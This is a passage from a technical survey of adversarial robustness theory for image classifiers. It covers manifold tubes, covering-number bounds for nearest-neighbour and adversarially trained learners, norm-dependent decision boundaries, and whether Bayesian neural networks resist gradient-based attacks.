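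The last row of the table comes from adding random noise to every training image while keeping its label. The noise had a typical Euclidean length of 4.8, which is 32 times the attack's budget. This effectively treats the noisy surroundings of each curve as valid data, much like the tubes in the next section. It removed 92% of the successful pixel attacks. Most of the remaining errors were again close to the true boundary, but a few were obvious mistakes.

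The defence worked less well as the number of pixels grew. At 120 × 120 pixels, Kindermans and Staats doubled the budget to 0.30 to keep the change per pixel the same, and the noise-trained network's accuracy fell to 88.52%. Under the most effective on-manifold attack, a normally trained network was 98.62% accurate, which was better than with fewer pixels. The extra pixels add directions that leave the manifold, but they don't add new kinds of curve.

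### Inputs that have no true label

Neither the program that labels the squiggles nor a person can label an image of static. Peck, Roels and colleagues (2017) derived minimum sizes for the changes that can alter a network's classification in *Lower bounds on the robustness to adversarial perturbations*. Gal and Smith were criticising this work when they objected that an oracle would need a correct label even for a blank image.

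The objection applies most to the error-region definition and its stricter variants, because only they need a true label at x′, which may not be a valid input. The prediction-change definition uses no true labels, and the corrupted-instance definition needs one only at the original input, which is valid by assumption.

Muthukumar and colleagues avoid the problem by counting only inputs inside the task's domain. They also require the changed input to keep its true label and be misclassified, so the true labelling itself has no adversarial examples. This works well as long as the domain is not too small. If it were the data manifold alone, nearly all of the regular attacks that Stutz and colleagues studied would fall outside it, and the best-known adversarial examples would no longer count. Muthukumar and colleagues assume that the set of inputs in each class is open, meaning that it contains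 a small ball around each of its points. A manifold with positive codimension contains no such ball, so their domain must extend some way off it. The definition doesn't specify how far, so whoever specifies the task has to decide.

Muthukumar and colleagues also propose a way of measuring changes that keeps the true label fixed. A direction is unsafe at x if moving far enough along it leads to a valid input with a different true label. For each unsafe direction, they measure how far a change goes along it as a fraction of the distance at which x's class ends in that direction. The largest of these fractions is the change's threat. A change with a threat below 1 can't produce a valid input with another label, so when changes are limited in this way, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree inside the domain. In practice, they estimate the unsafe directions from training images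 of other classes, so the guarantee becomes approximate.

Excluding invalid inputs also excludes garbage examples, which Gal and Smith want to count. A simple compromise is to make "don't know" the correct answer for blank images and static, so that garbage examples count as ordinary errors. However, this adds a boundary between images that show something and images that do not, and people are unlikely to agree on exactly where it lies.

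### How much of the manifold is vulnerable

Another way to avoid labelling invalid inputs is to count only the valid starting points and let the adversary go anywhere. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, develops a general theory of this kind. The model is a function f that is positive on the class in question and zero on its decision boundary. For each point x on the manifold, the escape energy φ(x) is the least effort needed to reach that boundary:

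φ(x) = the smallest cost of a change from x to a boundary point, over all permitted paths

Strictly, φ is the greatest lower bound of these costs. The cost can be a norm or any other measure of effort for which a detour never takes less effort than the direct change. The paths start on the manifold and may leave it. The escape set for a budget ρ consists of the manifold points with φ(x) ≤ ρ, and its probability under the data distribution is the vulnerable share.

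The theory uses no true labels, so it belongs with the definitions based on prediction change. For the model on the line that switches at 0.6, the escape energy is |x − 0.6| and the vulnerable share at ρ = 0.05 is 0.10, as before, which is the same score a perfect classifier would get.

Huang's main addition is a law for how the vulnerable share grows. Under strong regularity assumptions, the manifold divides into components, and raising the budget from ρ to ρ + t adds an amount roughly proportional to t^γ from each active component, where

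γ = (m − d)/β

Here m is the dimension of the manifold, d is the number of directions in which the escape energy is flat to first order, and β is the exponent with which it rises in the others. On the line, m = 1, d = 0 and β = 1, so growth is proportional to t. When γ is smaller, a slight increase in the budget exposes more of the data.

Huang also distinguishes whether an escape exists from whether a particular attack can find it, a difference that affected the latent search on the squiggles. The theory does not specify f, and the choice of f determines whether "don't know" counts as a failure. With f = p − 0.1, a point escapes from class 1 when it reaches the edge of the region where the classifier confidently answers class 0, while with f = p − 0.9 it escapes when the classifier stops confidently answering class 1. For the one-dimensional model with full coverage and ρ = 0.2, switching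 from the first choice to the second raises the vulnerable share of class 1 from zero to 43%.

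## Correctness in a tube around the manifold, and how many training points it takes

An input off the data manifold may have no true label, so a definition that needs one must supply it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, give any point close enough to valid inputs of a class that class's label. With these labels, they work out how densely the training points must lie on the manifold for a learner to classify all such points correctly.

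### The tube and the decision axis

Suppose that the valid inputs of each class i form a manifold M_i of dimension k, in an input space of n dimensions. The tube of radius ρ around M_i contains every input within ρ of it:

M_i^ρ = {x : ‖x − z‖ ≤ ρ for some z in M_i}

The tube of radius ρ around a sheet of paper is a slab of thickness 2ρ with rounded edges. The slab is three-dimensional even though the sheet is two-dimensional. In general, the tube has all n dimensions of the input space, however small the manifold's dimension k is.

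Under this definition, an adversarial example is an input in the tube around M_i that the classifier does not assign to class i. A classifier is robust at budget ρ if it is correct on the whole tube of every class. This applies the corrupted-instance convention to every valid input, since the tube contains exactly the inputs an adversary can reach from valid inputs with a budget of ρ. Errors on the manifold count because the manifold lies inside its own tube, and refusals in the tube count too. Garbage examples farther than ρ from all valid inputs do not count.

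The decision axis is the set of inputs that are equally near to two or more classes and no nearer to any other. Let R be the shortest distance from the data to this axis. R is half the shortest distance between two classes. To see this, take the two closest points of different classes. Their midpoint is equally far from both, and no valid input can be nearer to it, because that input would then be less than the shortest distance between classes from whichever of the two points belongs to a different class.

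For the concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, the Euclidean decision axis is the sphere of radius 1.15, and R = 0.15. For two circles of radius 1 and 3 in a plane in three-dimensional space, the axis is a cylinder of radius 2 that extends above and below the plane, and R = 1.

If ρ is less than R, the tubes of different classes do not overlap, and a rule that assigns each input to the nearest class manifold is correct throughout every tube. If ρ is greater than R, some inputs lie in the tubes of two classes, and every classifier gets them wrong for at least one of those classes. When the classes touch, R is zero and such inputs exist for every positive ρ.

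### The covering theorem

A learner has only a finite training set, not the whole manifold. A finite set of points on the manifold is a γ-cover if every manifold point is within γ of one of them, so a smaller γ means a denser training set. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare the nearest-neighbour classifier with a learner that is guaranteed to be correct only within R of each training point and may give any answer elsewhere. The second learner is their idealised model of adversarial training, which trains a network on attacks from a ball around each training input.

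For any ρ less than R:

- nearest neighbour is correct on the whole tube if the training set is a γ-cover with γ ≤ 2(R − ρ)
- the ball-based learner is correct on the whole tube if γ ≤ R − ρ

The proof uses only the triangle inequality:

1. Let q be an input in the tube around class i. Some valid input z of class i lies within ρ of q.
2. Some training point t lies within γ of z. It also belongs to class i, because the other classes are at least 2R from z and γ is less than 2R. The distance from q to t is therefore at most ρ + γ.
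3. Every training point of another class is at least 2R from z, and so at least 2R − ρ from q.

Nearest neighbour classifies q correctly if ρ + γ < 2R − ρ, or equivalently γ < 2(R − ρ). At equality there could be a tie. The ball-based learner classifies q correctly if q lies in the ball around t, which is certain if ρ + γ ≤ R.

For the spheres with ρ = 0.1, nearest neighbour needs a 0.1-cover and the ball-based learner needs a 0.05-cover. Neither condition depends on the input dimension n, so adding dimensions without changing the manifold does not increase the number of training points required.

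If noise moves the training points up to a distance s off the manifold, nearest neighbour is still correct when γ ≤ 2(R − ρ) − s. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives a probabilistic version of the theorem. If a test point is at least 2δ from every point of another class and has a training point within δ, moving it by up to δ/2 cannot change its nearest-neighbour label. The covering theorem allows the same perturbation size when R = γ = δ. With exponentially many random training points, nearly every test point has a training point within δ, and nearest neighbour reaches 99% robust accuracy.

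### Two parallel planes

On some manifolds a sparser training set would do. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell worked out the requirements for two flat k-dimensional pieces, one directly above the other at a distance of 2, so that R = 1. Away from the edges, an input at height ρ above one piece is at most √(ρ² + γ²) from a training point on that piece, by Pythagoras. It is at least 2 − ρ from the other piece. This gives:

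- nearest neighbour: √(ρ² + γ²) ≤ 2 − ρ, so γ ≤ 2√(1 − ρ)
- ball-based learner: √(ρ² + γ²) ≤ 1, so γ ≤ √(1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.5, nearest neighbour needs a 1.41-cover and the ball-based learner a 0.87-cover. The number of points in the smallest γ-cover of a large flat region is proportional to 1/γ^k, so the ball-based learner needs about 1.63^k times as many points. This factor is about 2.7 for k = 2, 135 for k = 10 and 18,000 for k = 20. It is at least 2^(k/2) at any budget below 1. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019), states this only up to a constant factor, which is safer because the proportionality is not exact for small regions.

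These figures compare worst cases. The nearest-neighbour requirement allows for misaligned training points on the two pieces. If one training point on the lower piece lies exactly below one on the upper piece, that single pair is enough, because the boundary between them is the plane halfway between the pieces. Such alignment does not help the ball-based learner, because its balls have to cover the entire tube.

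### How little of the tube the balls fill

The balls in the covering theorem have radius R, which is larger than the budget. Adversarial training normally uses balls whose radius equals the budget, and in high codimension these fill very little of the tube.

Let V_m be the volume of a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions. Around N training points, balls of radius ρ have a total volume of at most N V_n ρⁿ. To estimate the volume of the tube, attach to each manifold point a ball of radius ρ in the n − k directions perpendicular to the manifold. If ρ is small enough that these perpendicular balls do not meet, their combined volume is V_{n−k} ρ^{n−k} vol(M), where vol(M) is the length of a curve, the area of a surface, and so on. Dividing the first volume by the second gives

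share of the tube covered ≤ (V_n / V_{n−k}) × N ρ^k / vol(M)

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell state this bound for all manifolds. It holds for flat manifolds, but a saddle-shaped surface can have a somewhat smaller tube than the estimate, and the bound then needs a correction.

For a surface, V_n / V_{n−2} is 2π/n. If 100 training points form a regular grid on a square of side 1, and ρ = 0.1, every point of the square is within 0.071 of a training point, so the balls cover the whole square. But N ρ² / vol(M) is 100 × 0.01 / 1 = 1, so the balls cover at most 2π/n of the tube, which is about 6% in 100 dimensions and about 0.6% in 1,000.

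Nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, half of the tube above any point of the square is more than 0.0993 from that point. At that distance from the square, a ball of radius 0.1 around a training point extends only 0.012 sideways. At the full distance of 0.1, it contains only the input directly above its centre, so no finite training set on the square could cover the tube with balls of this size.

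The result depends on the balls having the same radius as the tube. Balls of radius 0.123 extend just over 0.071 sideways at a height of 0.1, so they would cover the whole tube away from the edges of the square, in any number of dimensions. A learner can use balls this large only if R is at least 0.123.

Salvatore and colleagues estimated that one class of CIFAR-10 photographs forms a manifold of about 20 dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional pixel space. Suppose that a manifold with these dimensions is flat and has so many training points that an average point on it lies in a thousand of the balls. By the same bound, the balls would still fill less than 10⁻²² of the tube's volume.

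A definition that requires correctness only within ρ of the training points therefore leaves almost all of the tube unconstrained. A classifier could satisfy it and still misclassify most of the inputs an adversary can reach from valid inputs outside the training set. The balls that Gal and Smith use can also leave most of the tube uncovered, but their classifier outputs "don't know" in the uncovered part.

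As with coverage, a random sample of fresh test points is enough to estimate the share of points that are vulnerable, even if the balls around the sampled points don't fill the tube. But the sample cannot show that this share is exactly zero, which the tube definition requires.

### Trained networks on circles and planes

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested networks with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units on two artificial problems. The first used the circles of radius 1 and 3, with 1,000 random training points on each, placed in spaces of increasing dimension. The networks became steadily easier to attack as the codimension rose. A nearest-neighbour classifier classified essentially all of the attacked inputs correctly, but the attacks had targeted the networks, not nearest neighbour.

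Most of the attacks moved inputs nearly at right angles to the circles. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell take this as support for their view that high codimension is a key source of adversarial examples. In high codimension, however, a random direction is also nearly perpendicular to a circle:

| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
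| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

The last column follows from the geometry alone. The attacks were much more perpendicular to the manifold than chance in codimensions 1 and 10, but slightly less perpendicular than chance in codimension 500.

The second problem used two flat squares of side 20, placed 2 apart. The training set was a grid of 450 points that formed a 1-cover, and the test points lay at the centres of the grid cells, as far as possible from the training points. Even after adversarial training with a budget of 1, the networks had adversarial examples at smaller budgets, and they had more of them as the codimension rose. In the follow-up, accuracy averaged over all tested budgets was 0.94 in codimension 10 and 0.87 in codimension 500.

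Those networks did better than the ball-based learner is guaranteed to. With a 1-cover, its condition γ ≤ √(1 − ρ²) fails at every positive budget, so it could be wrong immediately above each test point. Real networks evidently do not behave arbitrarily outside the balls, but they also made errors inside them. With 6,498 training points, which form a 0.25-cover, the ball-based learner would be correct at every budget up to 0.97. Yet Khoury and Hadfield-Menell report that denser training sets did not notably improve the networks in high codimension, which a shortage of training points cannot explain.

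Nearest neighbour scored perfectly on the squares at every budget and codimension. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the two grids line up, as the description of the data suggests, the classifier's boundary is exactly the halfway plane whatever their spacing.

The follow-up replaced the balls in adversarial training with Voronoi cells. The Voronoi cell of a training point contains every input closer to that point than to any other training point. The cells fill the whole space, and with dense data they are long in the directions perpendicular to the manifold. A learner that was correct on every cell would agree with the nearest-neighbour classifier everywhere, so it would need only γ ≤ 2(R − ρ). On the squares, training on Voronoi cells raised average accuracy from 0.94 to 0.99 in codimension 10, and from 0.87 to 0.92 in codimension 500.

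### Handwritten digits and photographs

On MNIST, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked a well-known adversarially trained network with changes of up to 0.5 in the max norm. The network's accuracy fell to 0%, while nearest neighbour classified 78% of the same images correctly. Nearest neighbour's true robust accuracy against changes of this size must be much lower than 78%, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a change of 0.5 can turn every digit into the same uniform grey image. A classifier can give that image only one label, so no classifier can have a true robust accuracy above about 11%, the share of the most common digit.

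An attack designed for nearest neighbour fooled that classifier but not the network. The altered images had begun to look like digits of the target class. Most people would call one of them an 8, but the network still classified it as a 0 with a confidence of 0.91. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reasonably suggest that the network's classification is as much an error as one caused by an ordinary adversarial example.

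An MNIST network trained with Voronoi cells had 76.3% accuracy at a budget of 0.4, compared with 2.6% for the earlier network, which was trained at 0.3. Both figures are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, because the two standard attacks used to measure them may have missed some adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, both methods had an average accuracy of 0.29 over all budgets.

### Why ordinary training fails in the tube

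Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, explain why adversarial examples arise when the data lie on a linear subspace. Each training step changes a unit's input weights by a linear combination of the training inputs. If those inputs all lie in the subspace, training leaves the part of the weights perpendicular to it at its random starting value. This part has no effect on inputs in the subspace, so it does not affect test accuracy, but an adversary can exploit it by moving an input off the subspace.

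They proved that when the perpendicular directions greatly outnumber the hidden units, a small perpendicular change very probably flips the network's answer. The bound on the size of this change is proportional to √(n/ℓ), where n is the total number of directions and ℓ is the codimension, the number of perpendicular ones. This factor is 10 if one direction in a hundred is perpendicular and about 1.4 if half of them are, and it never falls below 1. In this model, extra codimension therefore matters little once most directions are perpendicular. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, made the networks more robust.

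Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that the leftover weights would become negligible if training ran to convergence. In their model, each cluster of data has a small random shift off the common subspace. The network can use these shifts to fit the training labels, so its sensitivity to perpendicular changes remains after convergence. They prove that the change needed to make such a network misclassify shrinks as the codimension grows, and tends to zero in the max norm.

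### What the theorem requires in practice

To apply the covering theorem, one has to know the manifold's dimension, its extent and R. For real data nobody knows any of these exactly. Haldar and colleagues compared three standard ways of estimating the dimension:

| Data | Input dimensions | Local PCA | Maximum likelihood | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 13 | 15 |
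| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 28 | 32 |

All three give a codimension close to the full input dimension, so the volume bound is strong whichever is right. The size of a cover depends far more on which is right. Halving γ multiplies the number of points by about 2^k, which is 512 for a 9-dimensional manifold and more than 4 billion for a 32-dimensional one.

Covers need many points even in moderate dimensions. Covering a 20-dimensional cube of side 1 to within 0.5 takes about 10 trillion points in a regular grid, and no arrangement can do it with fewer than 40 million. By comparison, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The concentric spheres in 500 dimensions need far more points. The theorem applies to nearest neighbour there only if γ is below 0.3. Only 10⁻²⁶⁵ of the inner sphere lies within that distance of any one point, so a cover would need at least 10²⁶⁵ points.

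Estimating R from a sample of real data gives too large a value, because two classes can come closer together than any of their sampled members. R also depends entirely on the closest pair. One handwritten 1 identical to a 7 makes R zero, and the theorem then gives no information about any other digit. The vulnerable share that Huang uses avoids this problem because one ambiguous digit hardly affects it.

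A network must also be large enough to represent a boundary that fits between the tubes. A ReLU network's boundary is made of flat pieces, and separating tubes of radius ρ around the circles of radius 1 and 3 takes at least π / arccos((1+ρ)/(3−ρ)) straight segments. The minimum is 3 segments for the circles alone (ρ = 0), 4 at ρ = 0.5 and 23 at ρ = 0.99. For the spheres in 500 dimensions, the boundary needs more than 10¹⁸⁰ flat pieces at ρ = 0.1, by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's argument. This does not rule out an ordinary network, since 2,000 ReLU units can in principle divide the input space into far more pieces than that.

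### No boundary is best in every norm

The tube, the decision axis and R all depend on the norm. For the concentric spheres, the Euclidean axis is the sphere halfway between them, but the max-norm axis comes much closer to the inner sphere. In the max norm a "ball" is a cube. Rest a cube on the north pole of the inner sphere and enlarge it until its top corners touch the outer sphere. Its half-width Δ then satisfies

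(n − 1)Δ² + (1 + 2Δ)² = 1.3²

The centre of this cube is a max-norm distance Δ from both spheres, so it lies on the max-norm axis. Its Euclidean distance from the inner sphere is also Δ, which is 0.033 in 500 dimensions, compared with 0.15 for the Euclidean axis. Δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the dimension n grows. A classifier that learned the max-norm axis would be easy to attack in the Euclidean norm.

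Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that no single boundary can be optimal in all norms. This is true in general, but their example of two spheres does not prove it. They rate a boundary by its smallest distance from the data, and by that measure the halfway sphere is also optimal in the max norm. A point can move along a diagonal from one sphere to the other with a max-norm change of only 0.3/√500 = 0.0134. No boundary can be more than half that distance from both spheres, and the halfway sphere is half that distance from each.

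Two classes of one point each, at (0, 0) and (2, 1), give a real conflict:

| Boundary | Smallest Euclidean distance from the data | Smallest max-norm distance from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Best in the Euclidean norm | 1.12 | at most 0.89 |
| Best in the max norm | at most 1 | 1 |

In the max norm, squares of half-width 1 around the two points touch along the segment from (1, 0) to (1, 1). A boundary that stays outside both squares has to contain this segment, and (1, 0) is at a Euclidean distance of only 1 from the first class.

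A trained model's robustness often differs sharply between norms. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite tests in which an MNIST network trained for the max norm kept 35% accuracy under Euclidean attacks and 0% under attacks that change a limited number of pixels. Another model scored 80% under Euclidean attacks and 8% under max-norm attacks. The researchers who ran the tests described the first network as overfitted to the max norm, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that it did what it was trained to do. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) compared 30 defences in four norms. One defence trained in the max norm ranked first in that norm and in the bottom half in each of the others. The rankings also changed with the perturbation budget, so the best defence at one tube radius may not be the best at another.

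## Zero loss on the whole manifold: Bayesian networks with unlimited data

Covering a realistic data manifold can take far more training points than anyone has. Carbone and colleagues instead assume unlimited data and unlimited network width, so that every member of a Bayesian neural network (BNN) classifies the whole manifold correctly. Most attacks follow the loss gradient, which is the direction of input change that raises the loss fastest. Carbone and colleagues argue that, under their assumptions, the members' loss gradients average to zero at valid inputs, and they conclude that such a BNN is immune to gradient-based attacks. The same six researchers extended the argument in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024).

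### What zero loss can mean

Earlier work on very wide networks showed that gradient descent on unlimited data reaches zero loss if, among other conditions, the input distribution isn't degenerate. Here that must mean the data cover the whole manifold, since they do not fill the input space. Carbone and colleagues define a fully trained BNN as an ensemble of these zero-loss networks, which all agree on the manifold but may differ off it. The classes must also be some distance apart, because a continuous output cannot jump from 0 to 1.

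"Zero loss" is best not taken literally. The usual loss on a class-1 input is −log p, which reaches zero only if the logit, the score that the logistic function converts to p, is infinite. Any differentiable loss that is never negative also has a zero gradient wherever it equals zero, since it is at its minimum there. If the loss were exactly zero, each individual network would therefore have a zero gradient at every valid input, and averaging over networks would add nothing. The argument is not trivial if the loss is a small positive constant on each class's part of the manifold, or if it concerns the gradient of the network's output. Bortolussi and colleagues state their main theorems for the output.

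### The proof

If the manifold fills the space around a valid input x, then some ball around x consists entirely of valid inputs. The loss is constant throughout the ball, so its gradient at x is zero. The network is also right at every input in the ball, so no attack, gradient-based or otherwise, can succeed inside it. In this limit, a network can be vulnerable at x only if the manifold has positive codimension there, although positive codimension does not guarantee vulnerability.

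If the codimension is positive, the loss is still constant along the manifold, so any nonzero gradient is perpendicular to it. This step needs unlimited data because, with a finite training set, the loss can vary between training points.

The next step finds a partner for each network. For a network whose output has the perpendicular gradient v at x, the construction adds to that output a function that is zero on the manifold and outside a small ball around x, and has gradient −2v at x. The sum has the same values as before on the manifold, but its gradient at x is −v. With unlimited width, some other setting of the parameters produces a network whose values and gradients are as close to those of the sum as desired. Bortolussi and colleagues use an approximation theorem that ensures this for smooth, bounded activation functions.

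The last step depends on the prior. The two networks fit the data equally well, so if the prior gives them equal weight, the posterior does too, and their gradients cancel. Carbone and colleagues assume an "uninformative" prior, a term they apply to both a uniform distribution and a wide Gaussian.

This last step has a gap, because finding one partner for each network does not show that the networks with gradients near v have the same total posterior weight as those with gradients near −v. Bortolussi and colleagues state this equal-weight requirement explicitly and describe the earlier averaging result as a conjecture. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) gives a related warning that, although a 2020 theorem allows functions with almost any perpendicular gradients, a network's capacity and training restrict which ones occur in practice.

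### Two networks on a line

Let the valid inputs of class 1 lie on a line, and let t be the signed distance from that line. Suppose a BNN has two equally weighted members, A with logit 3+10t and B with logit 3−10t. Both logits equal 3 on the line, but their gradients there are opposite.

| t | p for A | p for B | Average p | Mutual information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0 |
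| 0.1 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.931 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.998 | 0.500 | 0.749 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.119 | 0.559 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.99 |

B switches from class 1 to class 0 at t = 0.3. The average never switches to class 0, because A always gives class 1 a higher probability than B gives class 0. The average only becomes less confident, and with ε = 0.1 it outputs "don't know" beyond about t = 0.155. On the other side of the line, A and B swap roles.

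If the weights are unequal, with 60% of the posterior weight on A and 40% on B, the average gradient on the line is no longer zero. At t = −0.5 the average probability is 0.471, so the predicted class changes.

### What the extension proves

Bortolussi and colleagues prove the cancellation for Gaussian priors when all the data from both classes lie in one linear subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin. They use the fact that a BNN with independent Gaussian priors becomes a Gaussian process as its width grows.

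In the proof, we move a valid input x a distance t perpendicular to the subspace. Its dot product with any training input stays the same, while its squared distance from that input and its own squared length both grow by t². The kernels of common wide networks depend only on these quantities, so their slope at t = 0 is zero. The average output at x is a weighted sum of the kernel's values between x and the training inputs, with weights that do not depend on t, so its slope at t = 0 is also zero.

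This argument works for any number of training points. Unlimited data are needed only to remove the gradient along the subspace. Individual networks can still have large perpendicular gradients, because the theorem concerns only the average of these gradients.

A finite network can have the same symmetry. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the corner pixels of MNIST digits, which are always black. The weights attached to these pixels are always multiplied by zero during training, so the data provide no information about them and their posterior is the same as their prior. Izmailov and colleagues also proved that, under independent Gaussian priors of equal variance, the posterior is the same as the prior for the first-layer weights in any direction perpendicular to a subspace that contains the data.

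Reversing the perpendicular part of every first-layer weight therefore gives an equally probable network. The new network agrees with the old one on the subspace, and its output after a perpendicular step of +t is the old one's output after a step of −t. So the average prediction is the same at equal distances on either side of the subspace, and its perpendicular slope at the subspace, where it exists, is zero for networks of any width.

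This affects how to read an experiment by Bortolussi and colleagues. They trained networks with one hidden layer to predict a number, using inputs on the line x₁ = x₂ in the plane, and measured the average slope perpendicular to the line:

| Hidden units | BNN sampled with HMC | Single network, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.056 | 0.434 |
| 64 | 0.061 | 0.261 |
| 512 | 0.013 | 0.123 |

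The BNN figures are for one of three assumed noise levels. Bortolussi and colleagues attribute the decline to increasing width. But if the prior treats x₁ and x₂ alike, swapping them leaves every training input unchanged, so the exact posterior average has zero slope at all three widths. The BNN's remaining slope would then come from imperfect sampling of the posterior, not from limited width.

The slopes can also cancel without Bayesian inference. In the two-layer networks of Melamed and colleagues, the perpendicular weights stay at their random starting values. A single network's perpendicular slope is very likely at least about 0.5 if half the hidden units are active and nearly all directions are perpendicular. But opposite starting values are equally likely, so the slopes would cancel in an average over many independently trained networks.

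### When the classes lie on separate pieces

The requirement that one subspace contain both classes is restrictive. Suppose that class 1 fills the line t = 0 in a plane and class 0 fills the parallel line t = 1. Suppose also that a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel of length-scale 0.5 has unlimited data, which fix its logit at 3 on the class-1 line and −3 on the class-0 line. At the class-1 line, the slope of its average logit towards class 0 is about −1.9.

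A wide BNN can approach this process, so a Gaussian prior does not always produce cancellation, even with unlimited data. Increasing the prior variance of the outputs does not change the slope. A shorter length-scale brings it closer to zero, to about −0.0003 at 0.2, because the two lines then hardly influence each other. This fits the expectation of Bortolussi and colleagues that the result should hold approximately on curved manifolds when only nearby training points affect a prediction.

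The slope does no harm in this example, because the model's prediction changes exactly halfway between the lines, which is the best possible boundary. A model can therefore be as robust as the problem allows even if its average gradient is not zero.

### Why a zero gradient is not enough

A zero gradient does not guarantee robustness either. Suppose every member of a BNN has the logit 3−300t². Each member then has p = 0.953 and zero gradient on the line. The logit falls to 0 at t = 0.1, and the predicted class changes just beyond that point. From about t = 0.132, the BNN is confident in the wrong class. The mirror symmetry allows this case because t² is the same on both sides of the line.

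An attacker who evaluates the gradient exactly on the line gets no direction from it, but can start slightly off the line. At t = 0.01, the logit has a slope of −6, and following that slope leads to the change of class. Real inputs are seldom exactly on a manifold. For example, rounding the colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph to the nearest 1/255 typically moves it by a Euclidean distance of about 0.06.

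Carbone and colleagues nevertheless write that their theorem makes any gradient-based attack ineffective. This is true only of attacks that stay on valid inputs and evaluate the gradient there. The theorem does not cover attacks that use no gradients, as Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge. Feng and colleagues accept the theory for the infinite limit, but not the accompanying experiments. They point out that researchers usually call a model robust only if it resists every perturbation within the budget, however the attacker finds it.

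Some Gaussian processes offer a stronger guarantee on a linear subspace. If the kernel depends only on the dot product, moving perpendicular to the subspace does not change the average logit. With an RBF kernel, the average logit shrinks towards zero but keeps its sign. If the members also agree on the subspace, no perpendicular change, however large, can change the predicted class. This follows from the shape of the whole function, which the gradient at one point does not determine.

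For finite networks, Izmailov and colleagues found that averaging can reduce accuracy on corrupted images. On MNIST, noise in directions along which the digits hardly vary reduced a BNN's accuracy much more than that of a single best-fitting network. The single network's training penalised large weights, which pushes the perpendicular weights towards zero, whereas the BNN keeps sampling them from the prior. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs, a BNN scored 44% and a single network 69%, although the BNN was better on clean photographs. These corruptions are not adversarial and are much larger than the usual perturbation budgets, but they show that an average prediction can be unreliable off the manifold.

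### Average loss and the loss of the average

Carbone and colleagues define the worst-case input as the one within the budget that maximises the average of the members' losses. They call it adversarial if the BNN's prediction there differs from the original one. But a BNN's prediction is based on its average probability, so there are two quantities an attacker might try to increase:

- average loss: the average over ω of −log p(x, ω)
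- loss of the average prediction: −log of the average over ω of p(x, ω)

In the idealised limit, all members give the same probability at a valid input, so the two gradients are equal there and the theorem covers both. Off the manifold, they can differ widely. For the two networks on the line, the average loss at t = 1 is 3.5 and keeps growing with distance, because B gives the wrong class an ever higher probability. The loss of the average prediction is 0.69 and stays below log 2, because the average probability stays above one half. A high average loss means that some members are badly wrong, but the BNN may still give the right class.

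An attack can also succeed while the average loss hardly changes. Suppose two members assign probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 to the true class, and a small change to the input raises the first by 1%, to 0.101, and lowers the second by 1%, to 0.891. These changes nearly cancel in the average loss, whose gradient in this direction is zero. But the average probability falls from 0.5 to 0.496, so the BNN now favours the wrong class.

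The loss of the average prediction is the right test because it depends on what the BNN actually outputs. Feng and colleagues recommend attacking it, and note that averaging the members' loss gradients gives a weaker attack for the usual convex losses. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, derive the gradient an attacker needs. For a class-1 input it is

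−(average over ω of ∇p(x, ω)) / (average over ω of p(x, ω))

Estimating both averages from a finite sample of networks gives a biased result, so they also construct an unbiased estimate. The same methods let an attacker target a BNN's uncertainty as well as its predicted class. The earlier problem remains, because even the correct gradient can be zero at an input with an adversarial example nearby.

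### How the assumptions compare with Gal and Smith's

Gal and Smith obtain correct answers on all valid inputs from a finite training set by building invariances into the model. Carbone and colleagues assume unlimited data instead, so they don't need to list the symmetries of the data. This assumption also rules out errors on the manifold, including those that Gilmer and colleagues found on the spheres.

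One explanation Carbone and colleagues suggest is that bootstrapping failed in Bekasov and Murray's test because resampling the data makes the ensemble members vary along the manifold but not off it. But Bekasov and Murray searched only on the spheres, so a lack of variation off the manifold cannot explain the errors they found.

The two papers differ more in how they treat inputs off the manifold. Gal and Smith assume that the members disagree strongly there, so their average is not confident. Carbone and colleagues rely on a symmetric posterior instead, and they remark that uncertainty at individual inputs does not seem relevant in their limit. In the example of two networks on a line, the posterior is symmetric and uncertainty also rises with distance from the manifold. At a distance of t = 0.5, the mutual information is 0.72 bits, which exceeds the 0.469 bits that Gal and Smith require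 for ε = 0.1.

Symmetry does not ensure such a rise. If every member has a logit of 3 at every distance from the line, the gradients are all zero and the posterior is symmetric, but the members never disagree. The BNN therefore has garbage examples far from the line, like the earlier one-dimensional model whose members switched only between the training points. The zero-gradient theorem allows these inputs, although Gal and Smith's conditions exclude them.

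## Whether real networks are unconfident away from the data

Gal and Smith's theorem applies to a network only if the network is unsure everywhere outside the balls around its enlarged training set. Ordinary networks are far from meeting this condition. The Bayesian networks that researchers have trained come somewhat closer, but they still confidently classify some inputs unlike the training data, and attackers can find those inputs.

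### Why ReLU networks are confident far from the data

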